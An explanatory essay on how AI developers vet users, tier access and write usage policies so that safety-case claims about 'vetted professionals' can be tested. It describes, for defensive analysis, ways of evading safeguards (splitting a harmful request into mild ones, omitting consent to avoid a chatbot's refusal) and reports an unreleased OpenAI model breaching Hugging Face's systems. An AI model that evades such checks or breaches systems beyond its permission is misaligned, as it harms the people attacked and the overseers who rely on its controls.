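# Usage policies, customer vetting and access tiers: making claims about who uses an AI system true

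## Why safety arguments depend on who the users are

Some developers of advanced AI systems, including OpenAI, publish rules on what customers may do, check who some of those customers are, and reserve certain capabilities for people they have approved. Their arguments that a system is safe to release often include a claim about who will use it, for instance that the users are vetted security professionals. If that claim is false, the argument can fail even if the rest of it is sound.

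### Safety cases and the users they assume

A safety case is a formal, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a stated way. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to sectors such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. Safety assurance in those sectors used to mean following fixed design rules, until accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s raised doubts about whether following the rules made anyone assess the safety of the whole system. Reviewers of a safety case presume that the system is unsafe, so the burden of proof is on the developer.

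Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Their example objective is that the system has a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The scope covers who can access the model and how. In their example, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant monitors activity and reports suspected rule-breaking to staff. If the developer changed the scope to allow only vetted penetration testers (people whom companies hire to break into their own systems and report the weak spots), it would need less evidence about what a random member of the public could do with the model, but much more about the vetting.

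The line about penetration testers is a user assumption, meaning a statement about who uses the system and for what, on which a safety case relies. Because of this assumption, the case applies to only one setting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that presents one safety case for using a system in its own AI research and another for offering it to the public through an API, which lets outside software send requests to the model.

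Who the users are matters to a safety argument mainly when the model has dangerous capabilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes two kinds of safety case against misuse. In the first, tests show that the model cannot give serious help with the harm in question, so it matters little who is asking. The second applies once tests do find a dangerous capability. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards are strong enough, and the paper proposes restricting access to vetted groups as one of them.

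Tests can also contain assumptions about users, and these are easier to overlook. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), the developer measures how long a red team, people whose job is to evade the safeguards, takes to get harmful requests answered. The team must have at least the means of a novice attacker. The measured times are therefore evidence about novices, and users who are trained specialists might get through faster.

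Critics have long objected that safety cases give a false sense of assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work. This objection applies to assumptions about users more than to most parts of a safety case, because a developer can quickly write that users are "vetted professionals" but may need months to find out whether that is true.

### One request, two users

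When a flaw in widely used software is public and a patch is available, a penetration tester might ask an AI model for a proof of concept, a small program that demonstrates that the flaw can be exploited. She needs it to persuade a client to install the patch, or to confirm that the patch worked. A thief who wants the same program to break in could make the request in exactly the same words. This capability is dual-use, meaning that it is useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm.

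OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) gives almost exactly this example. The default version of GPT‑5.5 declines to write the proof of concept and offers defensive help instead, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. For a user whom the company has vetted, the same request yields a working demonstration with documentation. The model still refuses to try the exploit on a live target at that level, but a separate model, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, will do so for a smaller group under stronger verification. OpenAI chose these examples, so they are evidence of how it intends the scheme to work, not of how reliably it does. OpenAI did not intend the first preview of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber to be significantly more capable than GPT‑5.5, and trained it mainly to be more permissive. Approval therefore mainly removes a refusal, and the safety argument has to depend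 on the approval where it used to depend on the refusal.

Developers already run classifiers, automated filters that flag or block requests and answers, but even a better classifier could not distinguish a legitimate user from an attacker by text alone when both send the same request. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone trying to make a virus evade immunity. Blocking the question fails the researcher, but allowing it leaves room for an attacker to split a plainly harmful project into a series of ordinary-looking questions. Asking users to state their profession in the chat doesn't help, because an attacker can claim to be a professional too.

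Wybitul proposes verifying users with evidence from outside the conversation, such as an identity document, an institutional affiliation or a government certificate for handling dangerous pathogens. He estimates that a basic identity check costs under $2 per user. Using data on how people use Anthropic's models, he also estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every pathogen-related question would affect only 0.85% of queries. The proposal is conceptual, and he reports no trial of it. He expects identity checks mainly to leave an audit trail and deter some people, and he reserves specialist certificates for the riskier material.

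Vetting shifts the hard judgment from the request to the person making it. It can admit someone who should be kept out (false acceptance) or turn away someone who should be let in (false refusal). False refusal harms security as well as business. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes ways of giving cyber defenders privileged access to AI, warns of an "offensive overhang" if developers withhold dual-use capabilities from defenders while attackers obtain similar ones elsewhere.

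### What each control can show

Developers have six main ways of making a user assumption true, and each yields a different kind of evidence.

| Control | What the developer does | What it can show at best |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy | Sets rules on what customers may do with the system | A promise |
| Identity verification | Checks that an account belongs to a real, named person or a registered organization | A name |
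| Purpose vetting | Checks that applicants do the work they claim and have a legitimate reason for the access | A reason |
| Access tier | Fixes which capabilities and safeguards an approved user gets | A limit |
| Account security | Protects the log-in against theft and sharing | Possession of the account |
| Monitoring | Examines requests, answers and patterns of use | Conduct |

The penetration tester and the thief can both accept a usage policy, and the thief loses nothing by doing so. Checking names doesn't separate them either, since both have one. Purpose vetting is the first check likely to separate them, if the developer confirms that the tester has an employer and clients and the thief cannot fake the same. An access tier then limits the damage from a wrong decision, for example by allowing demonstrations in a test environment and refusing attacks on live systems. Account security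 addresses the risk that the thief skips the application and takes over the tester's log-in. Of the six measures, only monitoring addresses what the tester does after approval. The claim that users are vetted professionals therefore needs evidence of their identity, their purpose and their control of the account. The stronger claim that they do only authorized work also needs evidence of their conduct.

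OpenAI's scheme is a trusted-access program, which gives vetted users capabilities that are blocked for everyone else. An approved user is someone whom the developer or an approved organization has admitted to a tier. The developer may never meet the user, because there is often an intermediary between them, which may be a cloud platform, a reseller, a contractor, or a company that has built its own product on the model. The approved organization may also contain an insider, a member who misuses properly granted access. Insiders have a real name, a real job and a valid log-in, so they could be detected mainly through their conduct. However, some customers have zero data retention, which means the developer does not keep their prompts and answers and so has less evidence for reviewing their conduct later.

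### Know-your-customer checks in banking

Most of these ideas are older than AI. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and what they want the service for, come from banking. In the United States they go back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The act required banks to identify the people conducting transactions, report cash transactions above $10,000 and keep records that investigators could follow, according to the *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws* by FinCEN, the US agency that administers the act.

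International principles followed in 1988, when the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from several countries, issued *Prevention of Criminal Use of the Banking System*. The statement had no legal force of its own, but it urged banks to make reasonable efforts to determine every customer's true identity and to refuse significant business to anyone who would not provide evidence of it. If the facts suggested crime, banks were to take measures such as ending the relationship and closing or freezing the account. The committee also admitted that a bank may have no means of knowing whether a given transaction is part of a crime.

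Over the following decades, supervisors required banks to learn more than a customer's name. An internal survey in 1999 found large gaps in many countries' KYC policies, and some countries had no policies at all. In response, the Basel Committee's *Customer due diligence for banks* (2001) called for a policy on which customers to accept, more extensive checks for riskier accounts, and active monitoring for suspicious behaviour. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) describes four core elements of the American version: banks must verify the customer's identity, verify who owns a corporate customer, understand the nature and purpose of the relationship, and keep monitoring it. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) repeat the last two duties.

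In banking, KYC covers a customer's name, purpose and conduct. Writers on AI sometimes use the term for much less. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* lists KYC among its protections and gives "login" as the example. On the scale above, a login shows only that the user has an account.

### From banks to AI developers

Shah and colleagues adapt the fuller version to AI. They suggest that a developer first decide which uses justify access to a dual-use capability, then ask applicants for a statement of intended use, much as universities review proposals for dual-use research. The developer could also ask for government-issued identification, consult lists of known terrorists and review the applicant's past queries. After approval, it would watch for signs that banks already use, such as connections from sanctioned countries, activity beyond the expected volume or a change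 in account ownership. When bank customers began splitting transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, lawmakers made that an offence. Shah and colleagues would likewise penalize attempts to get around monitoring. Wybitul's attacker uses a similar tactic, breaking one harmful question into many mild ones.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, presents know-your-customer (KYC) checks as a way to keep safeguards from obstructing science. A virologist with a legitimate need, for example, could use dual-use capabilities after verification. Safeguards would stay in place for recently created anonymous accounts but could be removed for enterprise customers. The paper also values the ability to revoke access, since a banned user would have to pass the identity check again before making another attempt. The proposal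 is weakest on enterprise customers, because a contract identifies the company but not which of its several thousand employees is using the system. The paper counts validating KYC information among AI's "wicked problems", which are open-ended and can't be settled by a technical fix.

The analogy with banking has limits, which affect how far a safety argument can rely on customer checks. Banks act under legal duties, whereas Shah and colleagues describe steps that a developer could choose to take. A bank that discovers a crime late can sometimes still freeze the money, but an AI developer cannot take back an answer, so more depends on the decision to admit the user. In an undated explainer, BlueDot also raises the concern that identity checks link what people confide in AI systems to a verified name. BlueDot wrote that no such scheme existed for AI, but that has been out of date since at least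 February 2026, when OpenAI announced its pilot in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

### Why the controls need a hosted model

These controls require a hosted model, which runs on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud platform. Users send requests and receive answers but never hold the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Someone else can therefore still decline a request, lower a user's access tier or close an account.

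If the developer publishes the weights for download, it loses that position. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own hardware and pass it on. Shah and colleagues note that fine-tuning, a further round of training on chosen examples, can easily remove the safeguards. The developer can still include a usage policy in the licence, and could ask for identification before the download. But the check would cover only the first recipient, and the developer could not see requests or withdraw access afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues call publicly released weights "irreversibly proliferated", a term they also use for a published guide to making bioweapons. Theft has much the same effect, so any claim about users depends on the weights being secure.

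Other developers' open models also limit how much safety a developer gains from being right about who its users are. *Asymmetry by Design* points out that access restrictions cannot stop adversaries from turning to open models just behind the most advanced ones. When OpenAI launched its pilot, it expected many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon. A developer that keeps a malicious user out can claim only that its own model did not help him, since he may have used another, and the advantage of excluding him shrinks as open models catch up. Where open models already match a hosted model, *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that the developer may do better to spread the capability among defenders as widely as it can, while still watching for misuse.

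## Writing the claim about users so that it can be checked

The claim "users are vetted professionals" is hard for a reviewer to test because it doesn't specify which users it covers, what the vetting consisted of or how many exceptions would make it false. Only the word "professionals" describes the users. "Vetted" describes something the developer did, so a developer that runs a poor check on every applicant can truthfully say that it vetted them all.

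Buhl and colleagues hold that a safety case has to be about outcomes, and that showing a team followed a good process isn't enough. Likewise, the claim about users has to be that the people with access are the people the argument assumes. Records showing that staff completed every step of the vetting procedure are useful evidence for that claim but don't replace it.

Developers' descriptions of their own users can also put more than one claim into a single phrase. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI describes its trusted-access program as a pathway for "legitimate cyber experts" to more capable and more permissive models. Legitimacy and expertise need separate evidence, since an extortionist can be skilled and a well-meaning student can lack expertise. The phrase also doesn't describe everyone in the program. The tiers start with ordinary users who want to secure their own code, so a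 claim about experts would have to name the tiers it covers.

### Six sub-claims

Suppose a developer approves a penetration-testing company with forty employees for a tier on which the model writes working exploits. A safety case can describe that tier's users as vetted professionals only if six narrower claims are true.

| Sub-claim | Evidence that would support it | Observation that would refute it |
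|---|---|---|
| The person is who they say they are | A valid identity document that matches the applicant's face; a reply through contact details that the developer found independently | The real owner of the name never applied, or one face appears on several applications |
| They do the work they claim, for a legitimate purpose | Confirmation from the employer; contracts with clients; a history of reporting flaws to software makers | The employer has never heard of the applicant, or a supposed client denies ordering a test |
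| Only they use the account | A log-in tied to a physical device; sessions that fit one person's working pattern | Simultaneous sessions in two distant places, or an offer to sell the account |
| Nobody reaches the same capability through an intermediary | A full list of the platforms and products that offer the capability, with the checks each one makes; failed attempts by unvetted testers | An unvetted tester gets a working exploit through a reseller |
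| Every member of an approved organization fits the claim | A current list of named users and their roles, with spot checks by the developer | A former employee still has a working log-in, or a listed user has no security role |
| Use stays within what the developer approved | A comparison of the logs with the clients' written permissions | A request targets a system whose owner gave no permission |

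The sub-claim about intermediaries concerns people who don't appear in the developer's records. Even a flawless audit of all forty employees would miss a stranger who gets the same exploits from a coding product built on the model. The developer therefore has to test this sub-claim by trying to get the capability as an outsider without approval.

The other five parts of the claim can each have a low failure rate while the claim as a whole has a much higher one. If each part held for 98% of accounts and the failures fell on different accounts, the claim would be false for 10% of accounts. A developer that publishes only its pass rate for identity documents therefore tells reviewers little about how many of its users are vetted professionals.

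An applicant's purpose is especially hard to establish in advance. An employer's letter and a history of reported flaws are facts about the past, but the safety case relies on what the applicant will do next. A tester with an excellent record and an accurate application can still take on a dishonest client a month after approval.

Splitting the claim also helps the developer choose a remedy after something goes wrong. A thief with a stolen log-in and an employee who has turned to crime might send identical requests. If the log-in was stolen, the sub-claim that only the approved person uses the account is false, and the remedy is better account security. Stronger log-ins wouldn't stop the employee, so in her case the developer needs to look at how her company chooses and supervises the people it gives access to.

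Some evidence that would refute the claim may never reach the developer. If the company has zero data retention, the developer cannot compare last month's requests with the clients' permissions, and a lack of complaints is weak evidence that everyone stayed within bounds. The developer also cannot tell that a log-in belongs to a former employee if the company doesn't report departures. The written claim should therefore state who would look for each kind of refuting evidence and how often. If nobody could observe evidence against a sub-claim, the safety case should label it an untested assumption.

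### Scope and expiry

Buhl and colleagues include assumptions in the scope of a safety case, such as how people will use the system. They also suggest giving a case a limit. For example, the developer leaves a margin for improvements to the system after release, such as a year's progress in prompting techniques, and has to prepare a new case once improvements exceed that margin.

A claim about users can have the same kind of limits. It might lapse when a new reseller starts offering the model, when the number of approved accounts doubles, or when the model gains a capability that the vetting criteria do not cover. Without such a limit, a developer could keep citing a claim that was true of its first hundred customers after admitting thousands more.

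A testable version of the original sentence might read: "Between January and March, every account that could obtain working exploits belonged to a named person whose employer had confirmed within the past year that they had a security role, and nobody else used that account." A reviewer could draw fifty accounts at random, call the employers and look for exceptions. The claim would still need separate sentences about intermediaries and conduct.

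### Share claims and absence claims

The word "every" makes that sentence strict, and a developer may prefer a weaker claim, such as "vetted people use at least 99% of approved accounts". This is a share claim, which allows a stated proportion of exceptions, and a random sample can test it. An absence claim, such as "no malicious actor has access", is false if there is even one exception.

The right kind of claim depends on how the harm would come about. If the damage grows with the number of bad users, as with spam or petty fraud, a share claim may be enough, because a few bad accounts can do only a little damage. If one user could cause the harm alone, the developer needs an absence claim. A 99% share among 1,000 approved accounts still allows ten in the wrong hands. To have a 95% chance that none of the 1,000 was in the wrong hands, the developer would need an error rate below about 1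 in 20,000 per account, assuming errors are independent.

The two claims are also about different things. A colleague who borrows a log-in counts against the share claim even if she is harmless, and a malicious employee with genuine credentials counts in its favour. Even a share of 100% would therefore not show whether a malicious actor has access.

CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, which OpenAI released to a small group of vetted customers on November 5, 2026. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of these flaws were previously unknown. A share claim would be too weak for this model, because a single malicious customer with even a fraction of such results could do serious damage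 before patches reached most users. An absence claim becomes harder to sustain with each added customer, and OpenAI planned to extend access within weeks to everyone approved for Daybreak Red, its tier for advanced security work.

A single malicious user disproves the claim that a system has none, but proving the claim would require checking every account. Finding none supports the claim only to the extent that the developer would have noticed any. A developer can make the claim easier to test by adding a time limit, for example "no malicious user keeps access for more than a week". This suits harms that take months of work, but is little use if one answer is enough to cause the harm. The developer can test the time-limited claim by measuring how quickly its staff detect and remove accounts that behave like an attacker's.

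### How one published safety case handles users

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* sets out a complete argument for a hypothetical AI assistant, with the claims numbered and nested so that the lower ones support the higher ones. In simplified form, the structure is:

- **C0:** The assistant does not raise the risk of a given class of large-scale harm above a set threshold.
  - **C1:** The only way it could do so is by helping novices along one particular pathway to harm.
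  - **C2:** With the safeguards in place and the developer following its procedures, the risk from that pathway stays below the threshold.
    - **C2.1:** The developer corrects the deployment within a month of identifying a rising risk.
    - **C2.2:** Tests of the safeguards give a cautious upper estimate of the risk one month ahead.
    - **C2.3:** That estimate is below the threshold.
  - **C3:** The safeguards stay in place and keep working for as long as the assistant is in use.

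Know-your-customer (KYC) checks and account bans come under C2.2. A user who repeatedly makes suspicious requests first loses access temporarily, then gets a warning, and then loses the account. In egregious cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. The KYC check is meant to keep banned users from returning, since a banned novice would find it difficult to open another account and would probably attract suspicion by trying.

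The developer assesses bans separately from the other safeguards because red team members who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for ways around the refusals and filters, and the results would be more volatile. In the main test, they therefore keep their accounts and take a time penalty for each ban they would have received. The developer sets the size of the penalty using a separate test of how hard the KYC check is to evade, so the case has one sub-claim that the main test is cautious (C2.2.1) and another that the estimated time penalty for bans is cautious (C2.2.2).

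Know-your-customer (KYC) checks therefore have a modest role in this argument. The developer claims only that a banned user loses a certain amount of time, which it uses in a numerical estimate of risk. It doesn't claim that its users are professionals or even honest. A claim about lost time is easier to test than one about character, because people can try to open new accounts and record how long it takes.

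The threat model, the description of who might attack and how, is narrower than "misuse" suggests. It covers only novices, defined as people with little or no experience relevant to the harm and less than $30,000 available. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Stating these limits in figures lets a reviewer see exactly who falls outside them, including a trained virologist, a professional penetration tester and a criminal group with a larger budget.

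The case deals with such people through C1, which rests on experts' assessment of tests of the model's capabilities. It depends on the developer being right that helping anyone more skilled would not raise the risk above the threshold. That may be plausible for a general assistant that mainly helps beginners catch up, but it is much harder to defend for a model like GPT‑6 Cyber, which OpenAI built to help security researchers.

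A trusted-access program also complicates the safety case, which requires the safeguards in the main test to fairly represent those in actual use (C2.2.1.3). If a developer relaxes refusals for approved users, the tested safeguards no longer represent the ones those users encounter. The developer could keep this safety case for the general public but would need a second one, built on the six sub-claims, for the approved group.

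The paper also concedes that its approach is hard to justify where a few requests could cause significant harm. If the first answer is enough to cause that harm, a ban that follows repeated suspicious requests comes too late, and so does a repair that takes a month.

### Vetted users in current rules and frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls a claim of this type "trust-based access". The framework covers models that could contribute to severe harm (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage). To address the risk from malicious users, OpenAI can argue that these users cannot get dangerous help from the model (robustness), that monitoring will stop them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale (usage monitoring), or that the people with access will not use the model in a way that creates the risk (trust-based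 access). Each plausible known route to harm needs at least one of these arguments, so in principle a claim about users could cover a route on its own.

Trust-based access makes an absence claim, since OpenAI allows for no acceptable share of bad users. OpenAI lists several supporting measures, including established customer relationships, identity checks that make users traceable, and obstacles to banned users who try to return in large numbers. But it lists only one way to test the claim, which is to widen access gradually while watching carefully for abuse. It also suggests measuring how many accounts a red team can create without detection, but as a test of usage monitoring. None of the listed tests would show whether someone posing as a professional could pass the vetting.

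Abuse among the first customers in a gradual release can refute the claim. Good conduct among them is weaker evidence for it, because early customers are often those the developer knows best, and their behavior shows little about later customers. OpenAI calls its lists illustrative, so it may run further tests for a particular launch.

The framework dates from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, after one of the company's unreleased models breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that would build on the framework. It still used the framework's thresholds on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity.

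The 2025 examples of trust-based access apply only to the "High" level, one below Critical. For a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, the 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. GPT‑6 Cyber has a Critical rating and vetted customers are already using it, so the published examples no longer cover the case in which the claim about users matters most. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A safety case for GPT‑6 Cyber would be an obvious place to define "vetted".

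Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has changed its approach more thoroughly. Earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a provision on trusted users within a system of required safeguards. Once a model had passed a capability threshold, Anthropic could deploy it only after implementing the AI Safety Level 3 safeguards and doing a follow-up assessment of the model's capabilities.

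Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) moved to version 3.0 in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8. The policy is organized around a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports, with provisions for external review. The August 2026 Risk Report covers Anthropic's models and mitigations up to July 15, along with its plans. A Risk Report is therefore the natural place for Anthropic to defend any reliance on vetted users, and an external reviewer could ask for the evidence behind each of the six sub-claims.

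In the European Union, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers the safety and security of the most capable models under the AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary of how it meets the code. OpenAI commits to considering how it releases and distributes a model, though the framework's section on mitigations sets no standard for vetting users. The company also records why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. For a claim about users, those conditions could include a new reseller, a leak of customers' log-ins or the discovery that an identity-checking supplier had been accepting forged documents.

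OpenAI also sets a much lower bar for serious harm in this document than in the *Preparedness Framework*. It counts the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. One person with a working exploit could plausibly cause $1 billion in damage, but causing hundreds of billions would probably take a larger operation. The same vetting program may therefore need to support an absence claim under this document when a share claim would be enough under the *Preparedness Framework*.

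## Writing a usage policy and giving it force

A usage policy takes effect through a contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) include its usage policy, so anyone who uses the service agrees to both. OpenAI makes compliance with its usage policies a condition of use, and requires users to give accurate registration details and not to share their log-ins.

The current version of Anthropic's usage policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users*, and OpenAI's revised policy followed on November 20.

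### What the rules cover

Each policy consists mostly of prohibitions that apply to every user. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has long lists of banned acts under headings such as weapons, critical infrastructure, surveillance and fraud. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) include many of the same prohibitions but are shorter.

The clauses on computer intrusion show the difference. OpenAI bans the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property", including malicious or abusive cyber activity. Anthropic bans eight kinds of activity, such as exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorization, but exempts lawful security work on systems that the user owns, that the owner has agreed to have tested, or that fall under an authorized bug bounty (a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws). A penetration tester can point to her client's written permission under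 Anthropic's clause, but under OpenAI's she has to trust the company to read the ban as covering only malicious breaches.

With the longer clause, a reviewer also knows to ask for evidence of the owner's permission. A short clause is easier to apply to an attack that nobody foresaw, but two reviewers may apply it differently.

Both companies allow some high-risk uses on conditions. In eleven areas, including medicine, credit and employment, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a model's recommendation before anyone acts on it or it reaches someone who might rely on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation, and a licence where the law requires one. The person affected must be told that AI was involved. OpenAI bans automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review, and requires a licensed professional to be involved when a tool gives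 tailored advice that requires a licence. These conditions are user assumptions too, and the developer can rarely observe whether they hold. If a clinic sends requests through an API, the developer sees the model's draft diagnosis but not whether a doctor read it.

A company that builds a product on the model has duties to its own users. Anthropic requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface, and sets extra rules for products that serve minors. Its policy also applies to the people who use these companies' products, many of whom have probably never read it.

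Some users' permissions differ from those in the published policy. OpenAI grants some partners exceptions case by case, each limited to the approved partner, use and conditions. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for government customers, and it offers adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. Anyone who cites the public policy in a safety case therefore needs to state which users have different terms.

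Anthropic needs only to suspect a violation to warn a user or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described similar penalties for users who repeatedly broke the rules, from a warning to temporary suspension and, in severe cases, a ban. OpenAI's current policy mentions loss of access and "other penalties", and users can appeal. Some responses are much milder. Anthropic's new policy forbids sustained, needless cruelty towards its models, and Tom's Guide reports that the main response will be for Claude to end the conversation. The user can usually start another immediately.

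### A stricter contract for vetted customers

Organizations that want OpenAI's more permissive cybersecurity models must accept another contract, the Trusted Access for Cyber addendum, in which OpenAI narrows the general policy. If the penetration-testing company with forty employees applies, a manager fills in a form about the company, its relationship with OpenAI and its intended use of the models. The company then warrants that the answers are "true and correct in all respects" and promises to report any material change.

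The manager also personally declares that the answers are accurate to the best of her knowledge after reasonable inquiry, and that she has authority to sign. The company's warranty has no such qualification, so an honest mistake by the manager could still put the company in breach.

Giving false or misleading information, or failing to report that an answer is out of date, is a material breach of both the addendum and the main services agreement. OpenAI may suspend or end access without a refund, demand more documents, add conditions or go to court. It can act at its sole discretion, so it doesn't have to prove the falsehood first. If someone uses the customer's credentials in violation of the addendum and a third party claims damages from OpenAI, the customer must cover the cost, including legal fees, and the main agreement's limits on the customer's liability don't apply. Government bodies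 that cannot lawfully accept the duty to cover these costs are exempt from it.

The addendum also lets the company give model access only to its own staff who need it, and only for legitimate, defensive and authorized security work. Here OpenAI explicitly permits the authorized testing that its general policy does not mention. The company is responsible for everything done with its approved log-ins and keys. It may not share them with outsiders, or sell access to the capabilities behind them, without written consent, and it must report suspected misuse immediately. The terms for government work are narrower still and exclude general corporate security and building the model into a commercial product.

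These clauses cover most of the six sub-claims behind "vetted professionals", but OpenAI gets only the customer's promise for each of them. The promise probably has the most effect on an established company, which has assets and a reputation to lose, and it might lead such a company to keep a proper list of users. A criminal who applies through a shell company has little to fear from a duty to pay damages. OpenAI says on the application page that it doesn't expect the program's measures to prevent all misuse.

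### What a policy does without technical enforcement

A usage policy gives users notice of the rules, even if the developer builds no filter and reads no logs. Users who know that something is forbidden may refrain from it, and those who go ahead will find it harder to plead ignorance. The policy also gives the developer grounds for closing an account, and possibly a claim for breach of contract. It is not evidence that users comply, because the developer would hold the same signed terms even if every customer were breaking them.

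OpenAI's changelog shows that it changed how it obtained such evidence. Until October 2022, developers had to wait for its approval after submitting an application built on its models. In November 2022, it stopped requiring them to register applications and relied on automated and manual monitoring to find violations. The November 2026 policy requires prior approval for platforms that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, but not for ordinary applications that use a model to power a feature.

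Developers don't enforce every rule by technical means. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) found that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even though their developers' terms ruled out professional advice. Some rules are nearly impossible to build into a model, because a phishing email can look identical to a harmless one.

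### Whether a court would enforce the terms

Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, doubt that US courts would enforce many of these terms, partly because AI companies may own little that they can license. A licence usually has force because the licensor owns a copyright and can sue anyone who goes beyond the permission it gave. AI companies generally claim no ownership of what their models produce, and the weights may be purely functional, which would put them outside copyright.

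Suing for breach of contract instead raises the issue of preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims. Courts in some jurisdictions will not enforce a contract term that forbids copying something copyright doesn't protect. A contract also binds only those who entered into it, so someone outside the contract who finds a model's output on a website doesn't breach it by using that output. Henderson and Lemley expect little help from laws against computer intrusion and bypassing digital locks.

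They consider bans on building competing models even weaker, because antitrust law may also defeat them. OpenAI's new policy includes a detailed ban on using its models or their outputs to help train substitutes. OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026) describes this ban as a clarification of existing restrictions.

The companies' behaviour gave the argument some support. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in December 2024, developers had suspended accounts, but none had tried to enforce its terms through damages or a court order. Almost all licences for open image generators prohibited fake intimate images of real people, yet no developer had sued the many users who made them. San Francisco's city attorney did sue the operators of websites that generated such images.

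The best reply starts from points that Henderson and Lemley concede. Terms of use can bind customers who deal directly with the company, and courts readily enforce online terms, too readily in their opinion. The provider of a hosted model can also monitor accounts and revoke access without going to court. The case for enforcing the Trusted Access addendum looks even stronger. A company that lies about its business to get access has broken a promise about itself, which has little to do with copying, so preemption seems a weak defence. No court appears to have ruled on such a clause.

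The reply works much less well for open weights, as California's AI Transparency Act illustrates. According to Henderson and Lemley, the Act requires developers to include a licence term that makes licensees preserve the system's ability to mark content as AI-generated. A developer that learns of a violation must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Revocation makes further use unlawful, if the licence is enforceable, but the model stays on the licensee's computer.

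For a safety case about a hosted model, the power to cut off a customer matters more than the prospect of winning in court, because a judgment would come long after the harm and the defendant might be abroad or bankrupt. Henderson and Lemley want statutes to define and restrict harmful uses, and they urge developers to rely more on technical measures.

### Custom chatbots that break the rules

Some of the best public measurements of compliance come from studies of custom GPTs, chatbots that OpenAI's customers configure with their own instructions, documents and links to outside services. OpenAI reviews these chatbots, partly with automated tools, before they appear in its public GPT Store. The studies therefore measure how well a policy works when the developer also checks products before release.

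In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested 782 custom GPTs in the romantic, academic and cybersecurity categories, which they found by searching the store for words such as "girlfriend", "homework" and "hacker". For each one, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote five direct requests that might elicit a violation and then judged the answers. The researchers classed a chatbot as non-compliant if any of its answers was a violation.

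By this standard, 58.7% failed. The failure rate was 98.0% for romantic chatbots, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. One cybersecurity chatbot refused to help with a monitoring tool when told that the target had not consented, but helped when this was left out, so anyone planning to spy on a partner could avoid the refusal by not mentioning consent.

Rodriguez and colleagues searched where they expected trouble, so the 58.7% doesn't estimate the failure rate of the whole store. The true rate within the sample may be higher, since longer conversations or disguised requests could expose more violations. They dropped disguised requests because three human annotators could barely agree on which answers to them broke the rules. They also had to write their own, more detailed criteria because OpenAI's short clauses led to unstable judgments in borderline cases.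 For direct requests, the automated judge agreed closely with a human, but the comparison covered only 40 answers.

Much of the fault lay with the underlying models. When the researchers put 688 of the sets of requests to plain GPT-4, it received the same verdict as the custom chatbot in 93% of cases. Closing a builder's account would not fix this. The team sent its evidence to OpenAI, which replied after five days and pointed them to a public form for reporting each chatbot individually. Two weeks later, seven of the reported chatbots were gone. Testing all 782 chatbots had cost $10.06 in model fees, so expense hardly explains why such checks aren't routine.

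Shen, Shen and colleagues tried to gather as much of the store as they could. Their system, GPTracker, collected 755,297 custom GPTs over eight months and, using an AI scoring system and human review, identified 2,051 misused ones across ten forbidden scenarios. That is about 0.3% of the collection, far below the rate in the other study. The two results are compatible, because the other team searched for likely offenders. Shen and colleagues' figure is best read as a minimum, since their system recorded only 28,464 conversation flows with the chatbots.

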